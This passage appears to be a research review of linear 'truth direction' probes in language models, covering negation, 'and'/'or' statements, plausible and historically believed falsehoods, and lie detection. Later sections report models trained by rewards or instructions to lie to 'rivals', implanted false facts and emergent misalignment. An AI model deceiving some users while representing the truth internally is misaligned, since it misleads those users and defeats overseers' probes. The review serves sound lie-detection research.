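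*Truth is Universal* found two such directions in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, in Llama-2-13B and in Gemma-7B. A classifier built on them was 94% accurate on simple statements. On 52 scenarios in which a model lied after some preliminary context, the classifier was 95% accurate and logistic regression was 79% accurate. A reader of the paper's online summary asked whether t_G was an elementary feature of the model or a combination of several others that happened to work on the test data. Bürger replied that he and his co-authors couldn't rule out a combination, but he pointed out in t_G's favour that it still worked on new topics, new kinds of statement and new final punctuation.

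Two later studies applied the same decomposition to other models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini's affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones, where t_G scored 0.954. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions was −0.415. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G. Vicidomini also computed the single direction along which activation differences between paired true and false statements of both polarities were largest. It had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G. In that model, at that depth, the difference that negation reverses is the larger part of what separates true from false. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G on the much larger Qwen3-32B and reports an AUROC of 1.0 on affirmative and negated statements separately.

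Training on both affirmative and negated statements removes only the features that negation reverses. The probe trained on statements about cities and translations had learned from both kinds, yet it failed the formatting test by von Klinski and colleagues. Bürger, a co-author of that study, now joins the others in calling for training data in which truth varies independently of such confounding concepts.

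### From early layers to late ones

Most of this work uses activations from a single layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained a separate logistic regression probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, probes trained on affirmative city statements were almost perfect on other affirmative city statements. Between layers 4 and 10, however, the same probes had an AUROC close to 0 on the negated versions, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the probes ranked both affirmative and negated statements correctly.

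They also measured how much of the truth-related variance t_G and t_P each explain.

| Layer | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | About 0.10 | About 0.38 |
| 12 | About 0.33 | About 0.33 |
| 16 and later | The larger share | Falling |

Variance grows with the square of length, so a direction twice as long accounts for four times as much variance. The variance ratio at layer 7 is close to four, so layer 7 resembles the example with association doubled, where the affirmative probe labels every negated statement incorrectly. Layer 12 resembles the original example, where the two directions are perpendicular.

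Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed. Poulis and colleagues infer that the two-dimensional picture reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. Marks and Tegmark had already seen something similar in LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false statements about cities were opposite for affirmative and negated statements in early layers, perpendicular around layer 12, and aligned in later layers.

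The evidence shows more clearly that the balance between the two directions changes across layers than that the formula is wrong. The same equation can describe every layer, with a long t_P in early layers and a short one in later layers. But truth does not always take up two dimensions of similar importance, as Bürger and colleagues' result suggested. Poulis and colleagues describe the early probes as mainly capturing sentence polarity, which is slightly misleading. Those probes separate true from false among affirmative statements, none of which contains "not", so they can't be relying on the presence of that word. More likely, the early layers register whether the city and the country match, and "not" affects the result several layers later. All of this evidence comes from one topic and from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

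The choice of layer is also relevant to a disagreement about which models have a consistent truth direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about one topic at a time and tested them on negations of the same statements. They argued that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann had attributed to the probes came from the model.

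| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

The kind of probe made almost no difference from the 13-billion-parameter chat model upwards. Bao and colleagues concluded that only capable models represent truth consistently across negation, and that simple probes are enough to find this representation when it exists.

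There are two reasons for caution about this. They count any AUROC above 0.5 as a successful transfer, so a probe that barely beats guessing passes. They also tested each model at only one layer, 12 or 13 in the smaller models. The other two studies found that the affirmative and negated directions were still perpendicular or evenly balanced at about that layer in Llama-3.1-8B and LLaMA-2-13B. A transfer score there depends on which side of the balance each topic falls. The trend with size is clear and agrees with what Marks and Tegmark saw for number comparisons, but a failure at one layer doesn't show that a smaller model lacks a consistent direction in later layers.

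Bao and colleagues left Bürger's method out of their comparison. They expected it to lose its advantage in capable models, where the affirmative direction and t_G converge. In a trial on yes-or-no questions about a passage, it also gave much the same output as the difference of means. But that trial didn't include negated statements, on which the methods would probably differ most.

A model that answers badly about negated statements may still have activations that accurately separate the true ones from the false ones. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models that developers had trained further to act as assistants. Probes decoded the truth of negated statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, including several base models whose answers were poor. The further training corrected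 the answers. To locate the change responsible, Laubrock copied activations from one version of a model into another. From the middle layers on, the change was in the activations of the tokens that follow the statement. In earlier layers, the statement's own activations also contributed, strongly in one of the four models traced.

### Sentences with "and" and "or"

A false negated statement is wrong as a whole, but a false "and" statement often has one true part. How often depends on how researchers build the dataset. Marks and Tegmark chose the two parts of each statement independently and wanted half of the statements to be true. An "and" statement is true only if both parts are, so each part had to be true with probability 1/√2 (about 71%). For "or" statements, that probability was 1 − 1/√2 (about 29%).

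| The two parts | Share of "and" statements | Whole sentence | Share of "or" statements | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 50% | True | 9% | True |
| One true, one false | 41% | False | 41% | True |
| Both false | 9% | False | 50% | False |

Of the false "and" statements, 83% therefore contain one true part. The same mixed pairs make up 83% of the true "or" statements.

A probe could do well on these sentences without its score depending on whether the whole sentence is true. For example, a direction could measure only how many of the two parts are true. With "and", true sentences would score 2 and false ones 0 or 1. With "or", true sentences would score 1 or 2 and false ones 0. The AUROC would be 1 in both cases, even though the direction carries no information about whether "and" or "or" joins the parts.

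A probe that only counts true parts would correctly classify every statement in both the "and" and "or" sets if each set's average were subtracted first, as researchers commonly do. This works even though the two sets need different cut-offs, between 1 and 2 true parts for "and" and between 0 and 1 for "or". The average number of true parts is 1.41 in the "and" set and 0.59 in the "or" set, so subtracting it puts the cut-off in the right range for each.

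Retraining doesn't expose the problem either. Suppose that a model has one axis for whether the whole sentence is true (1 or −1) and another for the number of true parts (−1 for none, 0 for one, 1 for both). The difference in means between true and false statements is (2, 1.17) for both "and" and "or" statements, so the two directions have a cosine of 1. This would look like strong evidence for a single truth direction, but about a quarter of that direction's squared length comes from the axis for the number of true parts.

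An informative test joins the same true part and false part once with "and" and once with "or". A truth direction should score the "or" version higher, while a direction for the number of true parts should score both versions the same. Pooling the full "and" and "or" datasets is a much weaker test, because a probe that only counts true parts would still reach an AUROC of 0.91.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on compounds of affirmative statements in Llama-3.1-8B. Every probe beat guessing on both "and" and "or" compounds, but on three of the six topics (animals, chemical symbols and Spanish translations) the results were clearly better for "and". A direction that tracked only the number of true parts would do equally well on both, so it wouldn't explain the gap. A direction for "both parts are true" would produce a gap, because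 it would be perfect on "and" statements but, with Marks and Tegmark's proportions, would reach only 0.59 on "or" statements, where it wouldn't separate those with one true part from those with none.

Models' own answers also suggest this difficulty. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked several models to judge statements as true or false under a neutral prompt.

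| Model | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 51% |

A weak probe result on "or" statements is little evidence against the probe if the 8-billion-parameter Llama model can hardly judge those statements when asked. The wording of the statements may partly explain the difficulty. Bao and colleagues noticed that in Bürger's datasets, on which Long and colleagues modelled theirs, the "and" sentences repeat the subject in full while the "or" sentences use a pronoun. Bao and colleagues restored the full subjects before testing and still found "or" harder, so wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

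Long and colleagues also trained probes on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on compounds and on more varied factual claims. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy peaked at layer 16, two layers later than on simple statements. They suggest this is because the model needs more processing to handle "and" and "or". In Gemma-2-9B, only Bürger's method gave steady results from layer to layer. Their probes read the last token before the model gives its verdict, so the probes may partly detect the answer the model is about to give.

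### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues extended the city statements to sentences that require counting. The simplest is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A harder version lists five cities, and the hardest lists six and involves two countries. Probes trained on plain city statements transferred well to negated statements, "and" statements and the two-city lists, but much less well to the longer lists.

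A probe trained and tested on two-city lists had an AUROC of about 1.0. With three cities the score dropped to roughly 0.8, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. Poulis and colleagues suggest that with two cities the model can check each one separately, as it would for an "and" statement, without counting. A direction for the number of matching cities would produce the same pattern. In a two-city list, more matches always bring the sentence closer to being true, but "exactly 2" of five cities is false when three of them match. Consistent with this, a probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city lists. Sentence length increases with difficulty in these tasks, and the study didn't check whether the models could answer the questions themselves, so the lower scores could reflect either a missing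 truth direction or the models' failure to work out the answer.

The arithmetic tasks use equations with one, two or three operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and the false ones are off by 1 to 10. Truth becomes detectable by probes at much later layers for these equations than for city statements. At layer 12, a probe for one-operation equations had an AUROC of only about 0.65. By layer 25 it worked well and also transferred to the affirmative, negated and "and" city statements, with an average AUROC of 0.96.

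No AUROC can exceed 1, so that average of 0.96 over three datasets means the probe scored at least 0.88 on each, including the negated cities. A direction that only tracked whether a city matches its country would have ranked the negated statements backwards. The equations contain neither cities nor the word "not", so the probe must have found something that correct sums share with true statements of either polarity. This is better evidence for a general truth direction than transfer from one city dataset to another, although it comes from one late layer of one model.

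The result doesn't extend to harder arithmetic. Probes trained on one-operation equations did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. A probe trained on two-operation equations scored below 0.65 on three-operation ones.

Poulis and colleagues then put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Probes trained on two-operation equations, which had transferred only weakly to the city statements, now reached an average of 0.96 on them. For the affirmative, negated and "and" city statements, the new directions were almost perpendicular to the ones found without the question. Replacing the question with unrelated text of the same length also rotated the directions, though less, and didn't improve the transfer. Since the true and false statements stayed the same, a low cosine between two truth directions can come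 from the prompt alone. Comparisons between different sets of false statements therefore have to keep the prompt fixed.

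## Likely, realistic and widely believed falsehoods

False statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" are also unlikely as text, implausible and not widely believed, so a direction found with them could track any of these properties. To separate these properties from falsehood, researchers have used false statements that are likely, plausible or widely believed.

### Likely text without facts

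Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish passages whose last token is likely from those whose last token is unlikely, then tested these probes on true and false statements. One passage with an unlikely last token is a programming question that breaks off after "I have installed python 3.7 together".

The probes were accurate on the Spanish translations, where the true statements are nearly always the more likely ones. They did worse than chance on other sets, especially those where likelihood and truth conflict, such as negated statements. Probes trained on true and false statements in affirmative and negated form do well on both kinds of set, so they can't be relying on likelihood alone.

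A truth direction could still include some likelihood. Suppose a model has one axis for truth and one for likelihood, and a direction gives them weights of 2 and 1.

| Statement | Truth | Likelihood | Likelihood only | Weights of 2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True affirmative | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| False affirmative | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| True negated | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| False negated | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

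The likelihood direction misclassifies every negated statement, as in the experiment. The mixed direction ranks all four groups correctly, and the only sign that likelihood affects its scores is that the gap between true and false statements shrinks from 6 to 2 when the statements are negated. A false statement with a very high probability could therefore score above a true one.

The control also leaves common belief untested, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge. And because the passages differ only in their last token, the control says little about how plausible a whole claim is. (Adding the likely-text direction to the model's activations changed its verdicts more than the probe's poor accuracy would suggest.)

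### Improbable, impossible and inconceivable events

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied plausibility in *Is This Just Fantasy?* using sentences that differ in a word or two. For example, someone might chill a drink using ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense). Sentences of all four kinds are about equally rare in ordinary text. For each pair of categories, the team took the difference between the mean activations at the full stop as a direction, then tested it on sentences from other datasets. Some test pairs use the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

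In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions sorted the test pairs as well as the probability of the whole sentence did, or better. They also matched people's judgements more closely. The team projected sentences onto three of the directions and used the results to predict what share of people would call an event possible. They made a second set of predictions from sentence probability. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B:

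| "Someone is about to…" | People answering "possible" | Predicted from directions | Predicted from probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

These models therefore represent something about plausibility that the probability of the text doesn't capture. Probability is still related to plausibility on average. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) found in *Shades of Zero* that models assign progressively lower probabilities to probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable sentences.

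Lepori and colleagues' directions show how much the choice of foil can matter, though none is a truth direction, because the sentences describe events and aren't true or false. The direction from probable to improbable events correlated strongly with people's ratings of how likely an event was, and only weakly with other ratings. The direction from impossible to inconceivable events correlated with how easy a sentence was to picture. Making the foil more absurd can therefore add a new component to the direction.

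Models also learn these distinctions at different stages. The distinction between inconceivable sentences and the others appears first, in smaller models, at earlier layers and earlier in training. The distinction between improbable and impossible events appears last. A probe might therefore identify absurd falsehoods in a model, or at a layer, where subtler ones are still hard to detect.

### Plausible false statements

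The dataset that Azaria and Mitchell used for their early lie detector contains absurdities such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) rebuilt most of it with more plausible falsehoods. They chose the false statements separately for each model they tested, using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model.

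For each fact, they put every alternative value from the dataset into the sentence and computed the perplexity of each version. They dropped any fact whose true version wasn't among the 10% with the lowest perplexity, assuming the model hadn't learned it. They then kept only false versions whose perplexity was less than 1.1 times that of the true one, and drew one at random, favouring those with lower perplexity. For "Tantalum has the symbol Ta", the original false version used Cs and the new one used Tm. The new false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones, so a probe that detected only likely text would do badly.

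The team used a small neural network as the probe, as Azaria and Mitchell did, and always tested it on a topic left out of its training. The table gives the probe's accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2-7b.

| Topic | Trained and tested on original statements | Trained on original, tested on plausible | Trained and tested on plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 89% | 93% |
| Inventions | 88% | 79% | 80% |
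| Chemical elements | 70% | 68% | 66% |
| Animals | 79% | 58% | 63% |
| Companies | 87% | 78% | 83% |
| Average | 83% | 74% | 77% |

Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points in the transfer test (third column). Retraining (last column) recovered a little over a quarter of that loss, even though the plausible set has only 1,570 statements, compared with about 6,000 in the original. In the other model, OPT-6.7b, accuracy at the best layer fell from 72% to 65%, and retraining didn't help.

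For cities, the topic behind much of the work on truth directions, plausible falsehoods made almost no difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell most for animals, but the new animal test set has only 116 statements, so chance alone could shift the result by several points. The team also removed facts the model seemed not to know and some of the easier kinds of city statement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the false statements. Because the probe is not linear, we can't use these accuracies to work out how far a truth direction would turn. They do show that the activations carry information about truth when likelihood doesn't help separate true statements from false ones.

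### Answers the model generated itself

Servedio and colleagues' second method produced much worse results. They took part of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and asked each model every question ten times. GPT-4o mini compared the answers with the correct one and labelled them true or false. For each model, they kept only the questions it got right about half the time. For one question, Llama 2-7b produced both "Guinevere's husband was King Arthur" and "Sir Lancelot was married to Queen Guinevere".

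A probe trained on answers from some quiz sources and tested on another averaged 59% accuracy at layer 16 of Llama 2-7b. On the model's answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, a retrained probe reached 51% and 52% on two random splits of the data. A probe trained on the original true-false statements reached 49% and 53%. Retraining also failed, so the kind of falsehood in the original training data doesn't fully explain the low accuracy.

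These results don't show that truth directions fail on realistic errors in general, because the selection kept only questions that the model answered sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Servedio and colleagues take such a mixture as a sign that the model has some knowledge of the fact but tends to hallucinate. It could equally mean that the model is guessing. For example, the model gave 1966, 1999 and 2010 as the year of South Korea's first Grand Prix, and only 2010 is correct. If the model has no information about which answer is correct, no probe can find the truth in its activations.

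An older test supports this explanation. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b continue true statements and labelled 245 of the resulting sentences by hand. They did not select topics on which the model was uncertain. When Servedio and colleagues repeated the experiment, the probe reached 73% accuracy with a tuned threshold, compared with an average below 60% on OPT's quiz answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two sets of sentences also differ in other ways.

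Inconsistent answers don't prove ignorance either. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) found that models consistently encode more factual knowledge than they express. In extreme cases, a ranking based on a model's internal states put the right answer above every wrong one, yet the model was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated attempts. To tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or the probe fails to detect it, researchers would need an independent measure of what the model knows about each question.

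### The same facts in unfamiliar wording

Some of the probe's errors on quiz answers depended on phrasing. It gave "Roquefort cheese is made from sheep's milk" a 79% chance of being true, but "The milk of sheep is used to make 'Roquefort Cheese'" only 49%. The false version with cow's milk got 85%. More realistic falsehoods usually come in more varied sentences, so a drop in accuracy may be due to the phrasing rather than the kind of falsehood.

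In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wording separately. They altered statements from four datasets by adding typos or stray punctuation, using the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, translating them into French and Spanish, or negating them. They then trained and tested new probes on each altered version, more than 2,000 probes across ten models. A probe trained on ordinary sentences might fail on altered ones because it learned the wrong feature, but if a probe retrained on the altered sentences also fails, the activations themselves separate true from false less clearly.

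On the original true-false statements, every method had an AUROC of at least 0.96 in Llama-3.1-8B. Typos, punctuation noise and Yoda's word order lowered the score roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. The model's own true-or-false answers got worse faster than the probes did. When the team kept only exam questions that the model had answered correctly, the probes started from a higher score but lost accuracy at much the same rate.

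Negation and translation did not fit this pattern. Negation did not make the text more surprising or lower the retrained non-linear probe's score, so early probes probably failed on negated statements because of their training data. The experiments with both polarities also suggest this. Translation did not measurably raise perplexity, but it lowered the score more than its effect on perplexity would predict, so unfamiliar text is only part of the explanation.

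Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge depends on superficial resemblance to their training text. That may be too strong for some of the changes made to the statements. A typo in a name can remove the information needed to judge the statement, and an automatic translation can introduce an error that makes the label wrong. A firmer lesson for comparing foils is that accuracy can fall when the new false statements are worded less familiarly than the old ones, even if the model's treatment of truth and falsehood hasn't changed.

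### Common misconceptions

The correct answers in TruthfulQA, an obvious source of widely believed falsehoods, are often denials. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six simple features of the answers, including their length, number of negations and amount of hedging. The classifier used neither the questions nor a language model. On the 790 pairs in the current version of the test, it identified correct answers with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Without the count of negations, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

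A probe trained on these answers could therefore score well above chance by detecting "no" and "not". The imbalance arises partly because denial is a natural way to correct a misconception, but it makes the data poorly suited to finding a truth direction. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern and released a set of 476 pairs, on which the same features reach an AUROC of only 0.528.

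### Falsehoods that people used to believe

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) draws a cleaner contrast, between false statements that a historical character would have believed and false statements that the same character would have rejected. Ten of the 15 characters were real people, such as Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character and category, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 short statements, half about the character's own field and half about general knowledge of the period.

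One believed falsehood for Darwin in 1882 is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". The rejected falsehoods include invented historical events, mistakes about subjects he knew well, and misconceptions people had abandoned by then. The truth probe is a logistic regression trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's datasets, which contained nothing like the old scientific theories. Its average scores in Llama 3.3 70B, before any role-play, were as follows.

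| Statements | True today | Character would accept | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted truths | Yes | Yes | +0.41 |
| Believed falsehoods | No | Yes | −1.10 |
| Rejected falsehoods | No | No | −0.97 |

The believed falsehoods score 1.51 below the accepted truths and 0.13 below the rejected falsehoods. If the probe tracked what people have believed, the believed falsehoods should score close to the truths. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because the probe was trained on plain text and then applied to statements in a chat format, which shifts all the scores. The two kinds of falsehood also score nearly the same at every layer, both in this model and in the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

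A new linear probe trained to separate believed from rejected falsehoods was 95.2% accurate, so the result is not due to the model failing to distinguish the two kinds. The new probe's direction had a cosine similarity of −0.003 with the truth probe's, well within the range expected for two random directions. This favours survival in the transfer sense, since a direction found with obviously false statements still puts once-respectable theories on the false side.

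The cosine is weaker evidence than it looks, because even probes that transfer almost perfectly between datasets can have cosines near zero. The nearly equal scores of the two kinds of falsehood are more convincing, because they directly measure how little the truth probe responds to the difference. It is also unclear how much of the 95.2% reflects belief. The instructions asked for superseded theories in one group and some fabricated history in the other, so a probe could partly succeed by recognising the type of claim.

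The "believed" statements here are ones that people believed in the past. Modern texts usually describe the aether as a discarded theory, so a model's training data contains many rejections of it. The labels for truth also come from present-day consensus, so a direction for "accepted by experts today" would give the same scores as a direction for truth. Truths that the character's contemporaries would have rejected, such as germ theory for someone living before the 1850s, fit either interpretation. They scored 0.24 below the accepted truths before any role-play, but that difference could easily be due to chance. A stronger test would use false claims that most people believe now, with the same grammatical form as the true ones.

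Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may track coherence or likelihood. Likelihood alone would be a strange explanation for these scores, since books repeat old theories far more often than fabricated errors. However, the researchers don't compare the scores with the probability of the text.

### What retraining on believed falsehoods would add

The experiment is a transfer test, so it doesn't show what direction researchers would find if they used the believed falsehoods as the foil. As with any change of foil, the new difference of means would equal the one found with rejected falsehoods plus the difference between the two foils' averages.

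That gap is only 0.13 along the truth probe. But the other probe's 95.2% accuracy means the two kinds of falsehood differ along another direction, and a retrained difference of means would include all of that difference.

How far the direction would turn depends on the length of the gap between the two false averages. Classification accuracy doesn't measure that length, because a short gap can separate two groups very well if the activations vary little along it. If the gap is perpendicular to the direction from rejected falsehoods to truths and half as long, retraining turns that direction by 27 degrees, or by 45 degrees if the two are equally long. Statements that share features typical of the old theories, such as scientific vocabulary, would also score lower on the new direction.

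A retraining test would again need a baseline for how much the directions differ by chance. With 120 statements for each of 15 characters, each foil has 1,800 examples. In the earlier hypothetical example with 5,000 dimensions, two foils of that size from the same source would give directions with a cosine of only about 0.76. A cosine of 0.76 between the directions from the believed and rejected versions would therefore not be evidence of a real change.

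### Falsehoods the model has come to accept

The two kinds of falsehood no longer score alike once the model plays the character. Sturgeon and colleagues measured how much each score changed when a prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to be a character such as Darwin. At layer 56, the scores of falsehoods the character believed rose by 0.86 relative to those the character rejected, and the difference was positive for all 15 characters. Two kinds of falsehood can therefore be interchangeable in one context but not in another. The believed falsehoods still stayed on the false side. Even after further training on 300 answers in character, they had moved only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one.

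Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly much more widely. Training on harmful medical advice moved the scores much further than training in character did. The scores of false claims that denied or praised historical atrocities moved 28% of the way towards the average for true statements. The direction also changed. Probes trained before and after the medical training had a cosine of about 0.58, compared with about 0.97 for the training in character.

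In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in models by training them on documents that presented the facts as true. Truth probes then tended to class these falsehoods as true, most clearly in multiple-choice questions and less so in conversations. A truth direction found with other false statements therefore fails to transfer to these if the labels describe the world, but transfers if they describe what the model treats as true. The second kind of label is more useful for detecting lies, because a model that repeats an error it treats as true isn't lying. Implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile, however, so training doesn't make models treat every falsehood as true to the same degree.

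## False answers given because the prompt asked for them

The easiest way to get a false answer from a language model is to ask for one. Researchers can tell a model to lie, give it a character who denies the facts, or reward it for misleading certain people. The false answers then come from different instructions than the true ones, so a direction found by comparing the two groups may track either the instruction or the truth of the answer.

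### Truth, obedience and the prompt

Suppose a prompt asks for either a correct or an incorrect answer to the question "Is Paris in France?" The instruction and the answer can combine in four ways.

| | Obeys the prompt | Disobeys the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | "Yes", when asked for a correct answer | "Yes", when asked for an incorrect answer |
| False answer | "No", when asked for an incorrect answer | "No", when asked for a correct answer |

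If every prompt asks for a correct answer, an answer follows the instruction exactly when it is true. The labels for truth and obedience are then the same on every example, so a classifier trained to detect truth ends up with the same weights as one trained to detect obedience, and the data can't show which of the two it detects.

Other pairs of cells cause other confusions. Suppose that truth, obedience and the prompt each add their own vector to the activation:

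$$x \approx \mu + \tau\,t + \omega\,o + \tau\omega\,p$$

Here τ is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and ω is 1 for an answer that follows the prompt and −1 for one that doesn't. Their product is 1 exactly when the prompt asks for a correct answer, so *p* is the prompt's contribution. The difference of means depends on which combinations of τ and ω the researchers include.

| Examples compared | What coincides | Direction |
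|---|---|---|
| True and obedient, against false and disobedient | Truth and obedience | 2(*t* + *o*) |
| True and obedient, against false and obedient | Truth and the prompt | 2(*t* + *p*) |
| True and obedient, against true and disobedient | Obedience and the prompt | 2(*o* + *p*) |
| All true against all false, with four equal cells | Nothing | 2*t* |

The direction 2(*t* + *o*) separates true answers from false ones as long as prompts ask for correct answers. When a prompt asks for an incorrect answer, the false answer follows the instruction and the true one doesn't, and the true answer's score minus the false answer's is proportional to ‖*t*‖² − ‖*o*‖². As with association in negated statements, the probe scores the false answer higher in every such pair if the model represents obedience more strongly than truth.

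Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, applies this algebra to two other labels: whether an answer is correct, and whether the model endorses it when asked afterwards. Lu tested four models on mathematics and on questions about film actors, fitting the direction on one subject and testing it on the other. The direction was the difference of means between correct and incorrect answers, and in all eight comparisons it ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. The data included all four combinations of the labels, but models usually endorse their correct answers, and when the combinations are unequal in size, the difference of means still contains some of the endorsement feature. As with Servedio and colleagues' quiz answers, Lu kept only questions that a model answered inconsistently, so the model may often have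 been guessing.

### A game with allies and rivals

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. On Alice's examples, the correct answer matches the model's output, so a probe fitted to them could be tracking either. When the team applied these probes to Bob's examples, probes at middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while probes at later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts.

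Bob's answers are often right, so the two labels still agree on many of his examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes a game in which the labels never agree. The prompt states a secret value, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1", and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give allies the true value and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters. Their meanings change on every trial so that a probe cannot succeed by predicting the letter.

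The probes in this game predict the flag's true value from the last token before the answer. The prescribed answer is the same as the true value on ally trials and the opposite on rival trials. On rival trials, a probe's AUROC for the true value and its AUROC for the prescribed answer therefore add up to 1, so a probe that scores 0.006 for the true value scores 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

The table shows how well probes at the final layer ranked the true value on rival trials. Some models learned from rewards to lie to rivals, and others followed an instruction to do so.

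| Model | Source of the lying | False answers to rivals | Probe fitted to allies only | Probe fitted to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, average of three runs | Rewards | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
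| Llama-3.1-8B, other training settings | Rewards | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B | Rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

A linear probe fitted to both kinds of trial recovers the true value perfectly from the same activations (last column), so the model still represents that value even when the score is near 0.

The models in the last two rows never learned the game. They gave every rival the same answer, which was false about half the time, and the probes fitted to allies still ranked the true value fairly well. The labels were as confounded for these models as for the others, so confounded labels make a reversal possible but don't guarantee one.

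Depth matters as well, as Mallen and colleagues found. In one of the Gemma runs, the probe fitted to allies worked well through the middle layers, then fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. A natural explanation is that the later layers prepare the answer, so the prescribed answer comes to outweigh the true value. The angles between the directions fit this. In four models trained with rewards, the final-layer directions from ally trials and from both kinds of trial had cosines of 0.53 to 0.59. If they were differences of means and the two features were perpendicular, those cosines would make the prescribed answer about one and a half times as strong as the true value, which is enough to reverse the ranking. (The probes used logistic regression, so this is only a rough estimate.)

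The comparison has two weaknesses. The probe fitted to both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, 700 against roughly 350, and nobody ran the comparison with equal numbers. The prompt also states the flag's value, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the input. A second version of the game addresses the second weakness by making the model work the value out, for instance from the lengths of two queues and a rule about which should be longer. In Gemma-2-9B under an instruction to lie, the probe fitted to both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. When the prompt stated the value, the trained Gemma models had reached 1.000 by layer 4. The later rise suggests that the probe detects something the model computed.

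Filling all four cells separated the true value from the prescribed answer within the original game, but the resulting direction was specific to that task rather than a general truth direction. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial in that game scored as low as 0.282 when the experimenter applied it unchanged to the queue version, although a newly fitted probe reached 1.000 there.

### Two probes that fit equally well

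The same game shows how confounded labels can mislead a retraining test. In a version where the model answers with the digit itself, the experimenter gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions about lying to rivals. Probes fitted to ally trials separately for each wording scored anywhere from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, but a single probe, fitted with one reference wording and applied unchanged to the other 14, always scored between 0.875 and 1.000. The low scores from the separately fitted probes are therefore not good evidence that some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth.

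For one wording, the new probe and the unchanged one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986. Both probes fit the ally trials equally well, and the fitting procedure happened to produce the one that fails on rivals. Researchers should therefore check a retrained probe's low score against a transfer test before concluding that the model itself has changed.

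### The same statements after two prompts

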